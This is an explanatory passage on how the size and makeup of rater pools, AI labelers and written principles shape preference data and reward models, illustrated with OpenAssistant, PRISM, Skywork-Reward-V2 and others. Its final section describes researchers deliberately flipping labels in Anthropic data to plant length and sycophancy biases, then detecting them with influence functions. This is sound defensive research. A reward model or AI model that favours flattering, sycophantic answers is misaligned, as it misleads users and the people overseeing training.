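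The labelers' instructions also changed between training and evaluation. When producing the training data, labelers had to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers differently in each phase, even if their own preferences stayed the same. A reward model trained on the first set of labels learns both the contractors' preferences and the priority on helpfulness, which the researchers later reversed.

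### People the developers did not hire

To detect a shared habit, researchers need judgments from people who did not go through the same hiring and instruction. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with respondents from 60 demographic groups on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these came to the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

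Some models matched people much better than others, but the models tended to match the same groups best. Elle ranked the groups from best to worst matched for each model and found an average correlation of 0.67 between the rankings, where 1 means identical orders. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. Overall, the models came closest to people from the American South with lower levels of formal education.

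A test within one rater pool could not have found such a pattern, but it is unclear whether raters caused it. The seven models may have learned similar opinions from the text used to train the underlying language models, or from overlapping preference data. The method might also favour divided groups, because a model that gives all the answers to a question nearly equal scores will seem closest to whichever group was most evenly split. Survey opinions also differ from choices between two replies by an assistant.

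A more direct test would be to train a reward model on one pool's choices and score it on another pool's choices between the same answers. MultiPref would allow this because both crowdworkers and experts judged every pair. Jha suggests that reward models would inherit the differences between the two pools, but did not train any.

Even a very different pool of labelers can't express a preference about a trait that all the answers share. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used outputs from models that had already learned to imitate the labelers' example answers. If those examples had all shared a certain tone, both answers in a typical pair would have had it too, and labelers could not have chosen an answer without it.

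In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta researchers measured a similar problem in more recent models. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose between answers selected to express different values. The values varied on two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual freedom. Participants' choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and used another model to classify the answers. All 21 models leaned towards the secular and individual-freedom ends, and their range included only 41% of the participants.

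When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, as a developer might when collecting comparisons, an average of 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. With the first method, a rater who preferred a traditional answer would have had none to choose in about 85% of sets, whichever pool the rater came from.

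## OpenAssistant and PRISM: what changes with thousands of contributors

InstructGPT's team chose to work with about 40 people. More than 13,500 volunteers built the training data for OpenAssistant, an open-source chat assistant, yet a few of them still did much of the work. Recruiting more people lets organisers spread the labelling widely, but whether this happens depends on how they assign the tasks. PRISM's organisers limited each person to a few conversations, and participants contributed almost equally.

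### Volunteers competing for points

OpenAssistant's volunteers used a website that divided each conversation into small tasks. One person wrote a prompt, others replied in the role of the assistant, and others rated or ranked the replies. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report 152,867 human-written messages and 461,292 quality ratings. If the work had been divided equally, each person would have written about 11 messages and given about 34 ratings.

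A "small number of power users" contributed a significant proportion of the OpenAssistant dataset. Kilcher and colleagues plot the distribution but do not state anyone's share, so the effective number of contributors is unknown. If 100 people supplied half the contributions in equal amounts and everyone else split the other half equally, the effective number would be about 400. That is only 3% of the actual number of contributors, but more than 20 times the figure for WebGPT, where five people supplied half the data.

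The website encouraged volunteers to do many tasks by awarding points for each one and ranking people on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The published settings limited a person to eight unfinished tasks within five minutes but did not cap the total number of tasks. Writers also earned extra points when other people ranked their replies highly, which gave them a reason to suit the tastes of the most active rankers. A similar pattern appears on X, where volunteers write Community Notes to add context to posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) attributes a large share of the notes to a small number of the 227,702 people who have written them.

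OpenAssistant had three people rank each set of replies, a safeguard that most of the earlier projects lacked, and merged their rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs. The method counts how many rankers preferred each reply to each of the others, then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. One ranker's vote on a pair therefore usually matters only if the other two disagree. At the 72% agreement rate of OpenAI's summary project, they would disagree on 28% of pairs, whereas if only one person labels a pair, that person's label always decides the result.

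This did not limit the influence of the most active writers. OpenAssistant's models learned to imitate the volunteers' replies, and its reward models learned from rankings of those replies. A prolific volunteer could therefore influence both the assistant's style and the set of replies that rankers compared.

Kilcher and colleagues write that the most engaged users' values and interests are probably over-represented, and call for research on the effect of uneven contributions. They also surveyed contributors through the project's Discord server, and 270 replied, about 2% of the volunteers. More than 95% of respondents were glad to have taken part, though 41% found the tasks repetitive. The team expected active contributors to be more likely to reply, so the survey is a poor guide to the typical volunteer, though it may better reflect the views of the people who produced most of the data.

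A bigger pool also cannot correct a bias that comes from the instructions. In its guidelines, OpenAssistant told volunteers to penalise replies without adequate warnings or caveats, and not to rank replies by personal belief or length. If everyone followed these guidelines, the rankings would favour caveats regardless of the number of volunteers, much as InstructGPT's instructions may have encouraged hedging.

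In the files OpenAssistant released, each message has an anonymous code for its writer, but the ratings appear only as averages and the rankings only in merged form. Researchers can therefore calculate each writer's share of the messages, but not each ranker's share of the rankings.

### PRISM's limit of six conversations

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built PRISM to study how people's preferences differ (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 1,396 of them then talked to language models. The task took about 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

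Each participant was asked to complete six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the website recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, choosing between two of its answers at each turn. The models were told to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from dominating the ratings.

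PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what made an answer good and told them to use their own judgement, so its ratings come much closer to personal opinion than OpenAssistant's rankings do. It also used anonymous identifiers to link every rating to a survey of the participant's background and views.

Some people misunderstood the quota or lost count, but nobody completed more than seven conversations. The 1,500 people averaged 5.3 conversations, with a standard deviation of 1.7, including those who had none. From these figures,

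effective number = 1,500 × 5.3² / (5.3² + 1.7²) ≈ 1,360

which is close to the 1,396 who took part. This counts conversations. The figure for comparisons may be a little lower, because some people had longer conversations than others.

The limit also meant little data on each participant. The median was 19 comparisons, far fewer than the 65 or so needed in the earlier example to tell apart two raters with mildly different tastes for length.

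### Letting a few people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to study how the choice of raters affects people who weren't chosen. They had each group of raters pick its favourite from the 21 existing models, then measured how well that model suited a wider population. Ideally, they would have trained a separate language model on each group's feedback instead.

PRISM drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from a US sample balanced to match the census. For each draw, it selected the model with the highest average rating and looked up how the whole US sample had rated that model. It repeated the experiment using how often people chose a model when it was among the answers to their opening message.

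Smaller samples were more likely to select a model that the population liked less. Larger samples appeared at least as likely as smaller ones to reach any given level of satisfaction. Results were similar in the UK sample and when the researchers estimated the ratings for models a participant had never seen.

The missing ratings help explain why small samples did badly. Participants rated about 14 of the 21 models on average, so in a sample of ten, only about six people had rated any given model. Individual scores in PRISM have a standard deviation of 29 points, so a model's average from such a sample is uncertain by roughly 10 to 12 points, and a mediocre model could easily rank first by luck. With 100 people, the average is uncertain by 3 or 4 points.

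Ten people supplied about a tenth as many ratings as 100 did, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from including more people and how much from having more ratings. Separating the two would require comparing, say, ten people who each gave 60 ratings with 100 people who each gave six. PRISM's limit on conversations makes that comparison impossible with its own data.

Three further tests drew 100 people from only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. People outside the sampled group tended to be less satisfied with the model it chose. Compared with 100 representative participants, 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole but worse for non-white people. Kirk and colleagues warn that the samples are small, and that groups may have picked different models because they discussed different subjects, not because they had different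 tastes.

In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it was one of up to four options. Adding raters can help identify that model more reliably, but it cannot make raters agree on a favourite.

Ranking all 21 models was harder still. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. The top ten models were hard to separate with samples of 100 people, and almost any model could come near the top with samples of ten people. These experiments compare finished models, so they do not show how much a model would change if different people supplied its training data.

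### Thousands of raters with dozens of labels each

Community Alignment, the Meta dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, combines a large pool with more work per person. Its 3,603 paid raters made 233,319 comparisons, and the files include rater identifiers. The median rater made 67 comparisons and the average was 65, which suggests that the total was not dominated by a few very active raters, since they would have pulled the average well above the median.

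The busiest rater held 249 conversations of two to four comparisons each, so no rater supplied more than about 0.4% of the dataset. The top five together supplied at most about 2%. Even the most uneven distribution that fits these figures gives an effective number of raters above 400, and the actual effective number is probably considerably higher.

Published rater counts are not always reliable, however. The Meta team's comparison of datasets lists 115 raters for Anthropic's assistant data. This matches the number of general crowdworkers who answered Anthropic's survey, but it is probably not the number who compared responses, since 324 people took part in the red-teaming alone.

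The average and median number of annotations per person are enough to show that a pool is skewed. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of labelled Icelandic blog comments, 170 people made an average of 113.7 annotations each, but the median was 27.5. The less active half therefore made at most 12% of the annotations, and the effective number of annotators cannot exceed 108.

Organisers can avoid such a skew by giving each person the same amount of work. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of whether language models can simulate individual people's judgments, had 21 people evaluate 700 conversations from each dataset. It split the conversations into batches and assigned them evenly, so that three people judged each conversation and each person judged 100.

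| Dataset | People who contributed | Typical amount per person | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | over 13,500 | not published | unknown |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 comparisons | 400 to 3,603 |
| PRISM | 1,396 | 19 comparisons | about 1,360 |
| *Hotter and Colder* | 170 | 27.5 annotations | at most 108 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | 21 | 100 conversations per dataset | 21 |

A cap is a looser method, but if nobody supplies more than a share s of the data, the effective number is still guaranteed to be at least 1/s. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) let each person label at most 2,000 continuations of a conversation. That cap would guarantee an effective number of at least 117 in a dataset as large as Community Alignment, but only 5 in a dataset of 10,000 labels, so a cap should depend on the size of the dataset.

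### Spending a fixed budget

Managing thousands of raters takes a lot of work. The Meta team required every rater to complete ten practice conversations, tested their attention, and had auditors read a sample of their written explanations. It removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these checks. For 3,603 raters, the practice alone came to about 36,000 conversations, compared with 400 for a pool of 40. Some participants also needed help by video call to use the software.

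The variance formula for a pooled preference can be combined with these costs. If each rater supplies the same number of labels, the error for a fixed budget is smallest when

labels per rater = √[(cost of adding a rater ÷ cost of a label) × (σ² ÷ τ²)]

where σ² is the variance within raters and τ² the variance between them, as before. Expensive recruitment and careless raters favour more labels per person. Large differences between people favour more raters.

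Suppose a budget would cover 30,000 labels before recruitment costs, and recruiting each rater costs as much as 100 labels. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, in the pool's estimated preference for, say, long answers. In the "small differences" column, differences between people make up 2% of the total variance. The "large differences" column uses the earlier example, in which half the people pick the long answer 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time.

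| Raters | Labels each | Total labels | Error with small differences | Error with large differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,900 | 29,500 | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| 40 | 650 | 26,000 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 176 | 70 | 12,320 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 272 | 10 | 2,720 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In both cases, 176 raters give a better estimate than 40, with fewer than half as many labels. Increasing the number to 272 helps only when people differ a lot. When people differ only a little, 750 labels per person would be the best choice only if adding a rater cost as much as about 11,500 labels.

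That calculation concerns a single preference. A reward model also has to learn from many kinds of prompt and answer, so losing half the labels would reduce its accuracy somewhat, judging by the WebGPT team's experiments. A developer might reasonably accept a less representative pool in return for better coverage of areas such as programming questions.

The alternative is to train a small group more thoroughly. With small differences, removing every random slip by the 40 raters in the table would reduce the error only from 1.16 points to 1.12, because nearly all of that error comes from who the raters are. Training helps much more with mistakes that most people make. Thousands of untrained raters who never check links would still reward answers with broken ones, and training 40 people to check would prevent that. The case for a small trained pool over a large one is therefore strongest on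 questions of fact and weakest on questions of taste.

Selecting the most consistent people is also hard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgments varied within a theme, relative to random answers, in a dataset called PluriHarms. Most people were more consistent than chance. Consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad raters, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. This may be why OpenAI's summary team gained nothing by leaving out its raters with poorer agreement.

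### How many people should judge each item

Developers must also decide whether to show each item to several people or use the extra labels on new items. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, uses a standard formula to set the number of ratings per drawing. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing, the number needed for an average with a reliability of 0.75 is

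k = 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, rounded up

Reliability is the fraction of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between drawings. In an earlier collection of drawings, the correlation ρ₁ was 0.39 for creativity, so each drawing needs five ratings. The benchmark capped the number at 25, which is enough if ρ₁ is above about 0.11.

Similarly, for preference comparisons in which either answer is equally likely to win, a 72% agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, and the formula gives four raters per pair. But if the same four people judged every pair, the labels would look reliable even though they reflected only those people's tastes.

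Measuring how far people disagree takes more raters than finding an average. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimated polarisation, or how sharply raters split into camps, using different numbers of raters, and found little improvement beyond about 20 per item. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts. If opinion is evenly split between two answers, the share preferring one of them, as estimated from ten raters, is typically off by about 16 percentage points. The error is about 11 points with 20 raters and 5 with 100.

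Studies of model evaluation appear to conflict on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each of a set of documents ranked systems more consistently than two ratings for each of half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models using seven real datasets, and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make the results more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. The first study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test such large numbers. Its result applies more closely to a developer who can afford one or two labels per pair.

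Variance also depends on how raters are assigned to items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, giving each batch of items to a separate set of raters increased the variance because each set had its own habits, so reaching a statistically significant result took a larger budget. If one group judges all the medical questions and another all the cooking questions, an apparent difference between the subjects may be a difference between the groups. Mixing raters across batches avoids this problem without hiring more raters.

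## Skywork-Reward-V2: a small human-checked set multiplied by AI labelers

Developers can also enlarge a dataset without hiring more people. A few raters check a small set of comparisons, and language models, called *AI labelers*, use those examples to label the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to build a training set of 26 million comparisons with fewer than 20 people. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven public tests. The best earlier open reward model averaged 73.8 and was almost nine times its size.

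How far those few people's habits spread through the 26 million labels depends on how closely the AI labelers followed the examples.

### From 80,000 comparisons to 26 million

Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, AI models had written the prompt, the answers or both. The company began with 80,000 comparisons from its own earlier dataset.

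AI models first wrote a short description of each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. Raters then made the decision using these notes, which they corrected where necessary. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could also consult chatbots such as GPT-4o and Claude, but had to make the decision themselves.

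The next stage had eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on human-checked ones. It then looked for new pairs resembling those the reward model had found difficult. If the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability p, the number of new pairs was

8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

For each new pair, the team found up to eight similar human-checked pairs and put them in the AI labelers' instructions, along with the raters' choices and the corrected notes. Several AI models judged each pair repeatedly. The team took each model's most common answer and combined these across models.

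To filter the remaining pairs, which no one checked individually, the team trained another reward model only on human-checked comparisons. A pair could pass without a new label if its public label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the eight rounds or the AI labelers.

| Step | Comparisons | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 80,000 | Raters and AI labelers |
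| Eight guided rounds | under 1 million | Raters (fewer than 500,000) and AI labelers |
| Automatic filtering | about 39 million | AI labelers and reward models |
| Final training set | 26 million | |

Raters probably checked far fewer than 500,000 pairs. The team made 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each rater averaged more than 4,000 judgments, and there was one human judgment for every 220 to 330 comparisons in the final set. Some raters were also co-authors on the paper and helped without pay to speed up the work.

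### How a few people's habits could spread

Suppose AI labelers follow the raters' examples to a degree λ, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means copying them perfectly. Their rate of choosing, say, long answers is then

λ × (the raters' rate) + (1 − λ) × (the AI labelers' own rate)

The number of AI labels does not appear in this formula. In the earlier population, half like rater A and half like rater B, a pool of 19 equally active raters typically misses the true average by 6.9 percentage points. If λ is 1, 26 million AI labels will have the same error. If λ is 0, the raters make no difference, and the error is the AI labelers' existing bias. If λ is one half and the AI labelers favour long answers by 10 points too much, the typical error is about 6.1 points, slightly less than with the raters alone.

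Skywork's method could give an unusual rater extra influence. When a rater makes an odd choice, the reward model will probably predict it wrongly, so the team retrieves eight similar pairs, compared with only one for a choice the model predicts with 95% confidence. The odd choice is also likely to be among the examples given to the AI labelers when they judge those eight pairs. This is useful if the rater noticed something the reward model had missed, but it also spreads a rater's quirks to more labels.

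This would be worse if the raters specialised. Eight examples drawn at random from 19 equally active raters would come from about seven different people. But the team chose examples by similarity, so if one person had checked most of the medical questions, all eight examples for a medical question might reflect that person's judgment. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they divided the work among the raters.

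Repeated voting can also exaggerate a mild preference. If an AI labeler has a 60% chance of picking the longer answer on each attempt, the longer answer will win a majority vote over nine independent attempts 73% of the time.

### What the human checks added

After eight rounds, reward models trained with human guidance scored well above those trained without it:

| Training data after eight rounds | Average test score |
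|---|---|
| Original public labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI labelers and a reward model, without human examples | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed and added back | 83.0 |

The human-checked set clearly affected the result, and a separate experiment on the first round suggests that the raters contributed more by checking facts than by expressing their tastes. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Adding pairs that raters had judged from the text alone raised the score to 71.4, giving raters the AI-written notes raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search engines and chatbots raised it to 74.2. Each version used a different set of pairs, and these sets differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment may not be real.

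For evidence of copied taste, the subjective pairs matter more. Liu and colleagues relabeled their human-checked pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI labelers alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI labelers with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |
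| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

On objective pairs, closer agreement may mean that the AI labelers made fewer mistakes. Subjective pairs often have no correct answer, so the rise from 63% to 84% suggests that the AI labelers learned something about these raters' choices. They may have learned tastes that most people share, or the habits of this pool. Some of the retrieved examples may also have shared a prompt with the pair being judged, which would make it easier to match the raters' choices.

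The gains extended beyond the people who had checked the data, according to a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.3 on a set of 16,000 visitors' choices, compared with 62.2 for the company's previous model of that size. The AI labelers working together scored 75.7, although they did better than the reward model on questions with a verifiable answer, at 89.6 to 83.4. But public collections of Arena votes may have been among the 40 sources, in which case the reward model could have learned visitors' preferences from those votes.

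### Ambiguous pairs and lost disagreements

Liu and colleagues found that even trained raters often struggled to choose between two answers. They mention small differences in tone, different expectations about detail and safety, and "individual annotator biases". Sometimes the user's request was vague, and both answers were clarifying questions with slightly different wording.

The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs a rater could not decide. It estimated that about three-quarters of the pairs were objective. This suits fact-checking, but it removes some of the cases where people's tastes would differ most. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that telling raters to follow a guideline for each pair may also leave out minority preferences.

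Reversing rejected labels could remove more sincere but unusual preferences, because an automatic filter cannot easily distinguish them from mistakes. Both disagree with the reward model. When people checked samples of the filter's decisions, they agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. This is good evidence that most reversals corrected errors, but weaker evidence about minority tastes, because the check only measured agreement with the people doing it.

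The team avoided conflicting preferences because, in early trials, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. Liu and colleagues call this area understudied and suggest that personalised reward models might handle disagreement better.

### The AI model's own tendencies

The opposing view is that AI models already have strong preferences, which a few human examples cannot override. The best evidence is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice,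 such as "freedom".

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same comparisons in the same way. The comparisons came from the dataset that supplied Skywork's first 80,000 pairs. The gap between the two models narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, around 100,000 comparisons were enough to reduce this gap substantially, though reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

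Skywork built its reward models on Llama and Qwen but trained them on 26 million comparisons, far more than Christian and colleagues tested, so its data may have overcome more of the base models' original tendencies. Those tendencies may last longest in one-word answers about values, because such answers are unlike most of what people compare in preference datasets.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found signs of both influences in ordinary answers. Reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on, whatever preference data they were trained on. Reward models trained on comparisons made for the Tulu models also favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's earlier data did.

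Combining several AI labelers offers only partial protection, because they can share a bias. In *TaP* (2025), AI labelers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. This high agreement makes the labels repeatable, but it doesn't make them representative. AI labelers agree less on safety, where *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that every pair it tested disagreed on 10% to 20% of examples, even pairs from the same model family.

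Small changes in the procedure can matter more than the choice of raters. Jha found that when only the answer format changed, an AI judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of 500 pairs. AI judges also agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, and Jha suggests this may be because the judges' training included crowdworkers' preferences. This is untested, but if it is right, some of an AI labeler's tendencies come from earlier rater pools, perhaps including the crowdworkers in Anthropic's widely reused data.

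### Swapping one person's examples for another's

Researchers can measure how far AI labelers copy particular people by changing only whose judgments the models see. *PERSONAJUDGE* did this with four language models, giving each between one and eight of a person's past judgments and asking it to predict that person's next one. The person could prefer either answer or remain neutral.

When given examples from the person whose judgments they were predicting, the models were correct on 47.7% of judgments about harmlessness and 51.5% of those about helpfulness. With other people's examples, they scored 45.0% and 47.1%. The difference is small but statistically significant, so the models learned something specific to that person. On pairs where someone had disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that person's choice 36% to 37% of the time, barely better than random guessing among three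 options.

Explanations helped more than choices alone. With eight examples that included the person's spoken reasoning, one model correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness judgments, compared with 48.2% without any examples. Skywork's AI labelers saw notes that raters had corrected as well as the raters' choices, and those notes might convey a rater's standards better than the choices alone.

A model trained on one person's work can be recognisable as an imitation of that person, at least on some tasks. Chen and colleagues tuned models to each copy one of four people, then asked another AI model to identify the person from a single judgment and explanation. The identifying model did only moderately better than chance when the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The imitations were easier to recognise on the task where people had used a rating scale very differently.

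Human examples can also move different AI models towards the same standard. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, found that AI judges agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own labels when they were shown several people's labels. The comparison with the researchers covered only 30 items, and in one version the judges saw people's labels for the same answer they were judging. That version shows that AI judges use such evidence, but not how far they would extend it to unfamiliar questions.

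None of these studies shows how much the raters' habits influenced Skywork's 26 million labels. A direct test would have two groups check the same starting pairs, then give each group's choices to the same AI labelers and compare the resulting labels. Repeating this with different AI labelers would show whether changing the people or the models had the larger effect. Some labels would differ by chance, so the researchers would also need to run each version twice.

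It also matters whose labels are used to correct an AI labeler. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between an AI labeler's preference probabilities and people's, and names WebGPT as a possible source of human labels. Five contractors supplied about half of WebGPT's data, so correcting an AI labeler to match that data would move it especially towards those five people's preferences.

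### From examples to written principles

Developers can also give AI labelers a written standard in place of examples, as Anthropic did in its early work on Constitutional AI. This makes labels more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human raters with three AI models on whether users in a set of conversations had harmful intentions. For non-violent crime, the human raters were not unanimous in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the AI models, which had all read the same definitions. For harassment, the figures were much closer, at 43 and 38.

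A written standard also removes the need to retrain raters whenever the rules change, because the models can use the new version immediately. But it gives the people who write it a lot of influence, since rewording one sentence could change millions of labels.

The leading laboratories now publish documents of this kind. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it says "plays a crucial role in our training process". The document lists five people as authors, two of them lead authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. This group therefore has some of the influence that a rater pool would have had.

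OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and trains its models to respect the boundaries in it. The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, so models could learn more of their style from preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that two aspects of style, length and formatting, were among the most common sources of disagreement between raters.

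Readers can examine a published set of principles and, in Anthropic's case, see the names of its main authors. Rater pools are usually harder to examine. HelpSteer2, the public preference dataset, has no rater identifiers, as Jha points out. Skywork's account is more informative than most. It gives the pace of the raters' work, the authors' involvement and an upper limit on the number of raters, but it omits the raters' backgrounds and how much of the labeling each one did. The effective number of raters is known only to be below 20, and two or three people could have provided most of the human guidance behind the dataset's 26 million labels.

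## Experiments on how far one rater can move a model

The most direct way to measure a rater's influence is to train one model on everyone's labels and another without that rater's labels, then compare the two. None of the preference projects described so far published this test for a single rater. The InstructGPT team came closest, training reward models that each excluded a fifth of the labelers. Most of the other evidence comes from estimates, simulations and proofs.

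### Training again without one rater

Suppose ten raters compare long and short answers that are otherwise equally good. One rater supplies 40% of the labels and prefers the long answer 90% of the time. The other nine split the rest equally, and each prefers the long answer 40% of the time. As in the earlier example, the last column of the table uses a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that is evenly split between the two answers.

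| Labels used | Busy rater's share | Pooled rate for long answers | Long answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 60% | 98% |
| All except the busy rater's | 0% | 40% | 2% |
| Equal numbers from all ten | 10% | 45% | 12% |

Nine of the ten raters tend to prefer short answers, yet the policy tuned on all the labels almost always writes long ones. Removing the busy rater reverses this, as does capping that person's share of the labels below 20%. Removal measures the busy rater's influence, but a cap is the fairer remedy if that person sincerely prefers long answers, because it still counts them as one of the ten.

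As with WebGPT's top five contractors, a real test would also need a model trained with a random 40% of the labels removed, to account for the smaller dataset. In the example, removing labels at random would leave the pooled rate within a point or two of 60%.

Leaving out one rater at a time can miss the combined influence of raters who share a preference. If two raters each supplied 20% of the labels and preferred long answers 90% of the time, removing either one would lower the overall share of labels favouring long answers only from 60% to 52.5%. The policy would still favour long answers, and neither rater would seem decisive. Removing both would lower the share to 40%.

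### Estimating the effect without retraining

Testing every member of a 40-person pool would take 41 training runs, before any repeats. Influence functions, a tool from the statistics of outliers, estimate the results from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The calculation estimates what would happen if one label counted slightly more in training:

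influence of label i = −g_valᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

- gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on comparison i. It has one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- H is the Hessian, a grid of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives a label less effect on parameters that the rest of the data holds firmly in place.
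- g_val is the gradient of the loss on a validation set, a separate group of comparisons that serves as the standard. The ᵀ means that the multiplication produces a single number.

A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would raise the validation loss, so the label is harmful by that standard. To estimate a rater's influence, one adds up the influences of all that person's labels. If the dataset holds n labels, then

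change in validation loss without the rater ≈ −(1/n) × (sum of the rater's influences)

In the ten-rater example, the formula underestimates the effect of removing the busy rater's labels. The reward model has only one parameter, the score gap between long and short answers. Each label's gradient is the predicted probability of a long choice minus the outcome (1 for long, 0 for short), and H is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Estimating the change in the score gap itself means replacing g_val with −1 and reversing the sign of the result, which leaves −gᵢ/H for each label. The busy rater's 400 labels have influences that add up to 500. Dividing by the 1,000 labels in total gives a predicted fall in the gap of 0.5, compared with a true fall of 0.81.

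The estimate has the right direction but is too small, mainly because H describes all 1,000 labels and only 600 would remain. With the predicted gap, the tuned model would give long answers 28% of the time, while the true figure is 2%. The estimate is much closer for one of the other nine raters, who each supply under 7% of the labels. It predicts a rise of 0.056, and the true change is 0.060. Influence functions are therefore least accurate for the very active raters whose influence matters most, and retraining is worth doing for those few.

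Influence scores depend even more on whose labels make up the validation set. If the validation labels are a random sample of the same pool's work, 60% of them favour long answers, g_val is zero, and every rater's influence comes out as zero. The busy rater's labels look harmful if the validation labels come from the other nine raters, and helpful if they come from the busy rater.

### Biases planted in Anthropic's data

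Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores could find biased labels. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic. In one, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In the other, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. They then trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each version. For the validation sets, they chose comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and either short or free of flattery.

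The influence scores detected the length bias with an AUROC of 0.80 and the sycophancy bias with an AUROC of 0.711, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Other scoring methods, based on how unusual a comparison was or how uncertain the reward model was about it, reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores also detected more of the altered labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

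As few as 50 validation comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The AUROC fell to 0.620 with a validation set from HelpSteer2. The method also takes fairly little compute. For 100,000 comparisons, preparing compressed gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds.

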